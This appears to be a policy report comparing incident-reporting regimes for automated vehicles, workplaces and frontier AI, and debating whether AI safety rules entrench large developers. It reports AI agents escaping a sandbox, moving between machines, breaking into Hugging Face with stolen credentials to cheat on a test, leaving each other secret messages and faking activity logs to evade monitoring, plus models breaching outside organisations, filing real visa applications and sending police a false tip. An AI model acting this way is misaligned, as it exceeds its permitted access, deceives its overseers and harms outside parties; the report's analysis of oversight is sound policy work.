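In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Until then it had received few timely notifications, and they varied between manufacturers, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). The order covers driverless cars and systems that steer and control speed while a driver watches the road. Companies must report a crash if the system was on in the 30 seconds beforehand and someone died or went to hospital, or if the crash involved a pedestrian or another vulnerable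 road user (Mondaq, *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*).

An amendment to NHTSA's crash-reporting rules for autonomous vehicles, effective 16 June 2025, gave companies five days to report instead of one. It also ended the duty to report some crashes with less than $1,000 of damage and the requirement for several companies to report the same crash, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). Fewer duplicates make the data cleaner, but a fall in reports after that date may not mean fewer crashes.

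The order lets NHTSA learn of serious crashes quickly and punish companies that conceal what happened. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

The reports can't show which company is safest, because the order doesn't require companies to say how far their cars drive. A company with 100 crashes in 50 million miles has half the crash rate of one with 20 crashes in 5 million miles, but it looks worse if only the totals are known. The totals also depend on detection, since a carmaker whose vehicles transmit data automatically will learn of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain.

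Crash reporting misses dangerous behavior that doesn't cause a crash. In July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers, including by blocking ambulances, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

The same month, five years after the order, NHTSA announced a $5 million project to gather data for the first performance standards for automated vehicles, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). The agency evidently could not write those standards from crash reports alone.

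### Inspections and publicity at work

Every system so far depends on someone's willingness to report, whereas workplace inspections let outsiders look for themselves. Inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, which can make inspected companies look more dangerous than others. But California chose some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that inspectors could have visited but did not.

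Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages or sales. This is stronger evidence than any available for reporting systems, because the workplaces were randomly chosen for inspection.

Inspections may do even more if other companies hear about them. In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began to issue press releases about employers facing penalties of at least $40,000. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff as a natural experiment, comparing what happened at other workplaces after penalties just above and just below it. The violations in the two groups were probably much alike, but only the higher penalties led to press releases.

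Compliance at other facilities improved by 73 per cent after an OSHA press release, according to Duke University, and Johnson also found fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve the same effect. Johnson found signs that employers wanted to avoid a costly reaction from their workers.

Edwin Foulke, a former head of OSHA, doubted that the effect of publicizing safety violations would last. He also complained in Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* that an employer with 100 minor violations and a $5,000 penalty would escape publicity. The policy also works through local newspapers and unions, both of which have become weaker.

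### Choosing a design

A legal duty to report works best when somebody else is likely to notice the event. A plane crash is hard to hide, but often only the crew knows about a near miss, and they would learn to keep quiet if they feared punishment. Aviation rules therefore require people to report accidents and reward them for reporting mistakes. The hospitals that reported 5 out of 15 events also had a legal duty to report, but few outsiders could have known about the other 10.

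AI failures also differ in how easily outsiders can detect them. Another company may notice if an agent breaks into its systems, but if an agent tries to escape during training and fails, the only evidence may be in the developer's own logs. The audits and site investigations that Anderljung and colleagues proposed would matter most for failures that outsiders are unlikely to detect.

Confidentiality helps ASRS and publicity helped OSHA. These results are compatible because a pilot who fears publicity can choose not to report, while an employer can't withhold what an inspector has already found. A law could therefore keep voluntary reports confidential but publish the findings of inspectors and accident investigators. NASA also publishes many reports with the names removed, so other pilots can learn from them. Removing names would protect AI developers less, because there are so few of them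 that rivals might guess which one had the incident.

The law also has to define near misses broadly enough to cover the equivalent of a blocked ambulance. But a broad definition brings in many trivial reports, so the authority needs enough experts to pick out the important ones.

Giving companies immunity is riskier than giving it to pilots, who may die in the accidents they cause. If a safeguard costs a company $10 million and leaving it out brings an expected fine of $15 million, the company installs it. But if a prompt report cancels the fine, the company saves money by leaving the safeguard out and reporting what goes wrong. Excluding deliberate violations from immunity, as ASRS does, would remove much of this incentive if the authority could prove intent. A law could instead give immunity to employees, since they often see a failure first.

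The investigator should be separate from the regulator, because the regulator may have helped cause the accident. The NTSB named the FAA's placement of the helicopter route, and its failure to act on warnings, as part of the probable cause of the Washington collision. An AI regulator that had certified a model would have the same reason to avoid criticizing its own decision. But a separate investigator can't impose fixes. Of the board's 50 recommendations after the collision, 33 went to the FAA, which can decline them. The board does track each recommendation and publish its assessment of the response, so the public can see which fixes have not been made.

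## How AI incident reporting laws handled the incidents of 2026

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's SB 53 was the only state law in force that required frontier developers to report safety failures. California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the breach.

### What developers have to report

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report any critical safety incident, which means one of four events:

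- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

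A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Only the last of the four events can be a near miss. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that late amendments limited the events involving stolen weights and loss of control to cases that result in death or injury. If spies stole a model but had not yet hurt anyone with it, its developer would not have to report the theft.

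*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that New York and Illinois use the same definition. The European Union's AI Act has its own. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which adds deadlines.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
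|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| **What developers report** | "Critical safety incident" | "Critical safety incident" | "Critical safety incident" | "Serious incident", such as a death or serious harm to health, property or critical infrastructure |
| **To whom** | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
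| **How fast** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Near misses** | Only some deception of the developer | Only some deception of the developer | Only some deception of the developer | Not by themselves |
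| **Internal use** | Yes, with regular risk summaries | Yes, with regular risk summaries | Yes, with regular risk summaries | Unclear for models not yet on the market |

If an incident puts lives in immediate danger, all three states give developers 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The information on Illinois penalties comes from a summary by Carahsoft, which sells software to governments.

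The state fines are small. In California they apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, some of which are worth over a trillion dollars. If the state discovered one hidden incident in ten, the expected fine for hiding one would be at most $100,000. Developers' main reasons to report are therefore that they want to obey the law or fear the embarrassment of being found out.

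A report can also be very short. California and New York ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use.

### Testing the definition on the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them and confined them to a sandbox, a closed computing environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that could fetch software from outside. They then moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They broke into Hugging Face partly with stolen credentials, reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on the test, according to Fortune (2026).

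Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing whose agents were responsible. It disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had carried it out.

Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only deception of the developer could have made the breach reportable. In July, Arnold and Llerena examined each part of that definition and found them all open to argument.

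At the time, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, the two non-profits that investigated the breach, published a report with strong evidence that they had. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking the logs was very likely an attempt to get around monitoring.

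The exception for evaluations applies only to a test designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. Arnold and Llerena's view that the exception probably did not apply is therefore closer to the wording of the law than KQED's view that it did. The exception would better fit an earlier case, in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and the model succeeded.

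The hardest condition to meet was a material increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought a break-in with limited damage was too remote from mass injury or destruction to meet it. But about 700 agents took part in a cyberattack that no human had ordered, and the law counts cyberattacks without human oversight as catastrophic risks. The law requires only evidence of increased risk, not an actual disaster, so a reasonable official could have decided either way.

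Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". He said this about two weeks before METR and Redwood published their evidence about the logs. His office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

A broader definition might not have produced an earlier warning. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident five days after Hugging Face did, well within California's 15-day reporting period. The law could have made a larger difference if that period had started in May, when OpenAI first detected irregular activity by its agents.

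OpenAI did notify authorities in the European Union, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The European rules fit the breach better because the Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI may have thought it had to notify them, or it may have done so as a precaution.

### What the investigators could not ask

The most detailed public accounts came from OpenAI and the outside organizations it gave access to. METR and Redwood found that around 1,200 agents had discovered a message board where they could communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. California received none of this information through SB 53.

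OpenAI restricted the outside investigation to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine the extent of OpenAI's security failures, how well its safeguards had worked, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report therefore mostly covers the agents' behaviour, with very little about the company's conduct.

Arnold and Llerena listed other facts that a regulator would need, such as how difficult the sandbox was to escape and what instructions the agents had received. If OpenAI had built a weak sandbox, the breach would raise more concern about the company's security than about its models' capabilities. A regulator could not judge the sandbox's strength from a report with only a date and a short description.

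California Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation that may answer some of these questions. Members of Congress have also asked OpenAI for key records, with little success.

### Who discovered the other incidents

In the following months, the public learned of several more cases in which models had acted outside their instructions.

| Incident | Who noticed first | How the public learned of it |
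|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face (July)** | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| **An OpenAI model escapes a sandbox and posts on GitHub** | Apparently OpenAI | OpenAI, in July |
| **OpenAI agents hijack a German website (May)** | Not publicly known | Reuters, in September |
| **Anthropic models break into outside organisations (from April)** | Apparently Anthropic | Anthropic, in July |
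| **Meta's agents get into an outside organisation's systems** | Apparently Meta | Meta, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| **An Anthropic model files visa applications (May and August)** | Apparently Anthropic | Anthropic, in October |
| **An Anthropic model sends police a false tip (July)** | Anthropic, in late September | Anthropic, in October |

ETV Bharat also reported similar incidents at Google. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

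In the visa case, a model could not load a practice copy of a government form, so it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Nobody was hurt, and there is no public sign that the model deceived Anthropic, so the case would not have been reportable under the state definition.

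None of the July cases triggered SB 53 either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. GovAI found that the public had learned of the recent incidents from developers, hacked companies, independent researchers and government evaluators. OpenAI's notice to the European Union is the only known report that a law may have prompted. But state reports are confidential, so a developer could have filed one without the public knowing.

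SB 53 may still have made the voluntary accounts more reliable. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and large developers can be fined for doing so. A company that chooses to describe an incident therefore has a legal reason to be accurate about how dangerous it was.

The July disclosures also show that one report can lead to others. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's breach, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. This is good evidence that sharing reports is useful, since a confidential report to one state agency might not have prompted other companies to search their records.

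In July, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed it in late September and told the police in early October. Police criticised the delay of about two months, but most of it passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A 72-hour reporting deadline would not have shortened that period, because it would have started only once the company knew enough to suspect an incident. To shorten the time before discovery, a law would have to require better monitoring.

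### The federal response

On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Congress has passed no law requiring this. At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for reporting incidents. Developers may be wary of reporting incidents to the Pentagon because it banned Anthropic in February.

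The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents.

According to Hoefer, the guidance defines a "super intelligence control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or security measures. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. An event falls into a different category if an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving. The guidance also defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

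This definition fits the 2026 cases much better than the state definition does. The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications probably would too. An agent that tried to leave its sandbox and failed could count as a near miss. The agencies also want developers to keep logs that agents cannot tamper with, find the root cause of an incident, and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. Developers face no penalty for ignoring any of this.

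California's first summary of the incidents reported under SB 53 is not due until January 2027, and New York's first summary under its own law is not due until 2028. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. California's summary may not settle this, because a year without reports could mean either that nothing reportable happened or that developers failed to report it. The state must also remove names and combine the cases, so other developers might learn little from the summary.

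### How GovAI's recommendations fit the cases

Of the seven recommendations GovAI made in September, the cases most strongly support its call for independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI did not let METR and Redwood investigate what it knew in May. An investigator with legal powers could have demanded the relevant records, as aviation accident investigators do.

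GovAI also wants rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it. The faked logs show why preservation matters. Tracing would have helped Hugging Face, which stopped the attack days before OpenAI realised its agents were responsible. In the German case, about four months passed before a news report publicly tied the hijacking to OpenAI. Tracing will probably depend on developers' records, because an escaped agent using stolen credentials is unlikely to identify itself honestly.

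GovAI also recommends that the laws cover near misses, but that change alone would not have ensured that they covered the Hugging Face breach. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) distinguishes near misses from harm events, which cause real harm. The breach was a harm event, but it caused too little harm to be covered by SB 53. To cover a breach like this, a new law would need either a lower threshold for harm or a rule that treats a small break-in as a near miss for a larger one.

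Extending reporting laws to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, as recommended, would probably change less in the American states than in Europe. SB 53 already covers internal use, and its reporting form includes a question about it. Most of the 2026 incidents were not severe enough to require reporting, whether or not the model was on sale.

There is mixed evidence for GovAI's proposed safe harbour, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents without such protection. However, OpenAI identified itself only after Hugging Face had revealed the attack, and any companies that stayed silent would be missing from the known cases. The pilot scheme GovAI suggests could test whether protection leads companies to report incidents that would otherwise stay hidden.

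Finally, GovAI wants developers to submit plans for fixing failures, authorities to check that the fixes happen, and the whole industry to learn from each failure. Leading developers accept at least part of this. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, calls for timely notification of the people who can act on the information. No state law requires developers to share what they learn with one another.

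### Too many reports

Broader duties could overwhelm the agencies that receive the reports, as happened in hospitals. METR has found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". Suppose a developer runs a million test tasks a month and an agent exceeds its instructions in one of every thousand. If each case counted as a near miss, that developer alone would file 1,000 reports a month. If an analyst could examine 20 reports a month, the agency would need 50 analysts to review them all.

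Arnold and Llerena would require quick, detailed reports only for the worst events. Developers could report the rest periodically, combining similar cases, and an agency could stop asking about a type of event once people understood it well. In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and his co-authors also count the sorting of incident information among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

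California has limited room to adjust SB 53. Lawmakers removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General make some changes by regulation, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The state's technology department must recommend updates each year to the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but not to the definition of critical safety incidents. OpenAI, which opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

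### Reports as evidence in court

A candid report might describe what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards were missing. Hoefer points out that these details would be as useful to someone suing or prosecuting the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The states exempt incident reports from public records requests, but the exemption does not protect a developer from the authorities that receive the reports. In Illinois, developers must report to the Attorney General, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), and the Attorney General is also the only official who can seek fines under the law.

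Matias and Zhang warn that New York's law gives some companies and people a reason to avoid reporting. They want to make reporting less burdensome and set strong standards on conflicts of interest. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the research institute IAPS, proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. The protection would have to be narrow enough not to reward developers for skipping safeguards.

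Employees can disclose information that companies would rather withhold. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger. A programmer without such a role who saw the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The duty to send regular summaries of risks from internal use could also discourage developers from assessing those risks. California requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from such use, so a developer that assesses less has less to send. The developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses these risks, but it writes the framework itself. Arnold and Llerena therefore recommend minimum requirements for the assessments.

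### Different deadlines

From January 2027, a developer may have to report the same incident within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and within 15 days in California. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's deadline a marked departure from California's. California's deadline runs from the discovery of the incident, while New York's can start once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

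This seems manageable as long as the definitions match and the reports stay short. The laws allow a developer to write one report within 72 hours, send it to every state and correct it later. The burden would grow if states began to require full investigations on different schedules, because the engineers who know the answers would also be trying to contain the incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring only a brief notice at first, and the details after the developer has dealt with the emergency.

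California and New York can also let developers follow a federal standard if it is at least as strict as their own rules. The standard can be a guidance document, so October's voluntary practices might qualify if a state found them strict enough. A developer that then chose to follow them would break state law by violating them.

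## Whether safety rules protect large developers or move development abroad

Tests, audits and incident reports cost money, and the largest developers can afford them most easily. Critics therefore expect large developers to shape safety rules to keep rivals out. They also argue that compliance burdens small firms most, even when nobody intends it, and that AI development will move from countries with strict rules to countries with lax ones.

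### Who wants the rules

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually get the regulation they want. Suppose a rule moves $5 billion a year from 100 million customers to five companies. Each company gains $1 billion and can afford to lobby for the rule, but customers lose only $50 each and may never hear of it. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a new airline onto the main routes since 1938.

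That board could reject an airline because the market already had enough of them. A safety regulator with a published standard has to approve anyone who meets it, so Stigler's example fits Jayapal's federal charters better than it fits a safety test.

Safety standards can still exclude rivals. In 1980 American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring faced competition from plastic pipe. The plastic pipe needed approval in a private fire-safety code that many states and cities adopted. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic, which lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastic pipe maker sued and won in the Supreme Court in 1988.

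Critics of pacing suspect the leading AI developers of seeking regulation to protect themselves from competition. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, replied to Amodei's September essay that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. If they demanded their preferred rules first, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

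Ingham reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, called Amodei's plan for leading labs to set joint standards "a cartel by any other name". Gomez has a commercial interest too, since Cohere would have to compete under standards its largest rivals had written.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) noted that Amodei called for audits in his September essay but did not mention product liability, which costs a company more as its products do more harm. In a second essay, on 30 November, he said developers should stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness even when they follow the rules, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Both steps weaken the critics'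 case, although a company can sincerely want a rule and still profit from it.

The largest developers support some bills. Anthropic backed the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. OpenAI supports the federal proposal from Obernolte and Trahan, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The June draft of that proposal combined twice-yearly audits and fines of up to $1 million a day with a three-year block on state laws about model development (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Large developers could therefore gain from a federal law that replaced stricter state laws, even if it did not keep rivals out.

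### Compliance costs and thresholds

If an audit costs $20 million regardless of a developer's size, it takes 20 per cent of the revenue of a developer that earns $100 million and 0.2 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion. Some safety costs grow with the business, such as the computing that OpenAI uses to monitor its models, so they take a more similar share of revenue from large and small developers.

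Little is known about what compliance with AI safety laws costs. SB 53 is probably cheap for the leading developers, because it mostly requires documents that they already published. Close outside evaluation may be expensive. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, to act as an evaluator. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 40 per cent of it on the same contract, though no state law requires anything on that scale.

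Most current proposals exempt small firms based on their revenue or spending, and Anthropic's June framework also exempts developers that don't train any model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The main proposals would therefore not apply to the start-ups that Townhall claims would fail a federal approval process.

Thresholds can also discourage firms just below them from growing. Many French labour rules start at 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found that unusually many French firms stop at 49. An AI developer just below a $500 million revenue threshold might similarly delay growth or sell itself to a larger rival. A common fund for evaluators, like the one in Gujarat, would reduce the jump in costs at the threshold if developers paid into it in proportion to revenue.

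A threshold based only on computing also covers smaller firms as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million in four years. Anthropic suggests reviewing the thresholds every year and eventually basing them on what models can do.

### What happened under Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how organisations use personal data. It offers some evidence of what happens when a costly rule covers firms of nearly every size.

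Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They found that the EU's privacy law, GDPR, led about a third of available apps to leave the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using an economic model, they estimated that consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps in the long run, not counting any gain in privacy.

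Many of the apps that left had few users, and some may have left because they misused data, which the law was meant to stop. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can tell in advance which will succeed. But Google also tightened its own technical requirements for apps in 2018, so a study that compares one worldwide store before and after the law can't fully separate the effects of the two changes.

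In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, the websites used 15 per cent fewer vendors for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17 per cent, which mainly benefited Google and Facebook. By the end of 2018 the overall effect had faded, but it persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

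Websites dropped small vendors without any regulator telling them to, probably because a well-known name seemed safer. AI customers could do the same. Even if the law exempted small developers from certification, a bank might still insist on a certified model, so the exemption would not fully protect those developers. A small developer could compete better if it could take the same test voluntarily at an affordable price.

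Both studies give reason for caution about broad rules such as Jayapal's charter, but they are much less relevant to laws such as SB 53 that cover only a few very large companies.

### How concentrated the industry already is

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. If sᵢ is the market share of firm i, the index is

HHI = 10,000 × Σsᵢ².

A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. American authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

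Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated a concentration index of about 1,150 for the use of frontier models in July 2026, which is slightly more concentrated than a market split equally among nine firms. The largest provider had 19 per cent of use. The index was even lower, at about 490, when based on the number of frontier models released in 2025.

These figures don't refute Sacks's claim of a duopoly, because they don't measure the whole market. The usage data come from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch between models, and leave out people who use ChatGPT or buy directly from a developer. Chinese open-weight models had about 66 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic, a share they are unlikely to have in the whole market. If two developers each had 40 per cent of all revenue and ten others had 2 per cent each, the index would be 3,240. Competition among good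 models can be strong even when there is very little among the best ones.

Most safety rules are newer than the leading developers' advantage, so they did not cause whatever concentration exists. Training a frontier model may cost $1 billion, so a $20 million audit would add 2 per cent to that cost. Akimitsu reports that one company supplies about 86 per cent of specialised AI chips. A newcomer's hardest problem is probably getting chips and money, though compliance could matter more to a firm that spends less on training.

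### Would development move abroad?

President Trump has argued that rules should be lighter because China could catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Townhall put the gap between Meta's open models and the best closed ones at about four months, without giving a source.

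Repeated delays could erase a seven-month lead. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Suppose American and Chinese developers both produce a new generation every six months, and the rule adds two months to each American one. China would then catch up within four generations. Catching up would take longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, since they would have fewer advances to copy.

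Amodei's answer is to slow China too, by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and cutting off remote access to data centres. American policy has been inconsistent. Lau and colleagues reported that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Members of both parties now want to add tighter controls to the yearly defence bill. Such controls would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors, so the suspicion of self-interest applies here too.

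Developers have withheld products from some places because of local regulation. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release a model that handles images and speech in the European Union, citing the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. It objected mainly to data protection rules, not AI safety rules. In 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the privacy regulator, then made changes and restored it within a month.

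No leading developer appears to have moved its headquarters or its training because of a safety law. Moving would do little to help a developer escape a rule about sales, because a developer in Dubai must still follow European law to sell in Europe. A rule about training is easier to escape, if the developer can find enough chips and electricity elsewhere. The checks on internal development that would have covered the Hugging Face breach are therefore more likely to drive developers abroad than checks before release.

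Since August 2023, China has also required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. A technical standard from 2024 requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions. Much of this regulation concerns political content, and the 2023 rules don't cover research that a company keeps to itself. The rules are not a substitute for tests of hacking or loss of control, but they show that an industry can grow even when companies need approval before launch. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's data for 2025, and American organisations released 68.

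### Would fewer developers be safer?

If rules did drive some developers out, the effect on safety would depend on the kind of disaster. Suppose each developer independently has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw each year.

| Danger | Chance with one developer | Chance with five equal developers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one developer has a flaw | 1% | 4.9% |
| Flaws affect more than half of all customers | 1% | About 0.001% |

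Having fewer developers is safer if a single escaped agent can cause a catastrophe, but having more is safer if the greater danger is that most banks and hospitals lose their AI systems in the same week. The benefit of having more depends on the developers' systems having independent flaws, which is less likely when they share software, such as the compression tool in which OpenAI's agents found a flaw.

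The table also assumes that the number of developers doesn't affect how careful each one is. Most of the race models assume that coming first is worth a great deal, and predict that more rivals make each developer less careful. Hörner's model of reputation predicts that rivals keep developers careful, but only if customers can notice poor safety and leave. A regulator may also find it harder to suspend a model when much of the economy depends on it.

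The effect on safety also depends on which developers leave. Losing a close rival would give the leader more time. If only distant followers left, the leading developers would compete as closely as before, and customers would have fewer alternatives. Costs that fall most heavily on small firms are likely to drive out distant followers, which is a safety reason to exempt small firms.

### When rivals agree on safety

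Developers could also agree to compete less. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they treat a plain agreement among rivals to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose.

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), legal researcher Nicholas Felstead explains that an agreement between AI labs to pause development could be illegal under antitrust law regardless of its benefits. Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might not count safety as one. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that bidding on price would endanger the public. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to outsiders, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that when the penalty is three times the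 damage.

| What developers do | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Share technical details of threats** | Low | A 2014 government statement accepts this for cybersecurity |
| **Decide separately to pause** | Low | They have made no agreement |
| **Hire the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses** | Substantial | One developer's failed test holds back another's product |
| **Agree to pause together** | High | A court may see a limit on output |
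| **Obey a law that requires a pause** | Very low | Following the law is not a conspiracy |

The features that would make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties for cheating, would also help prove in court that an agreement existed. A lawsuit filed in 2026 already accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow AI, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

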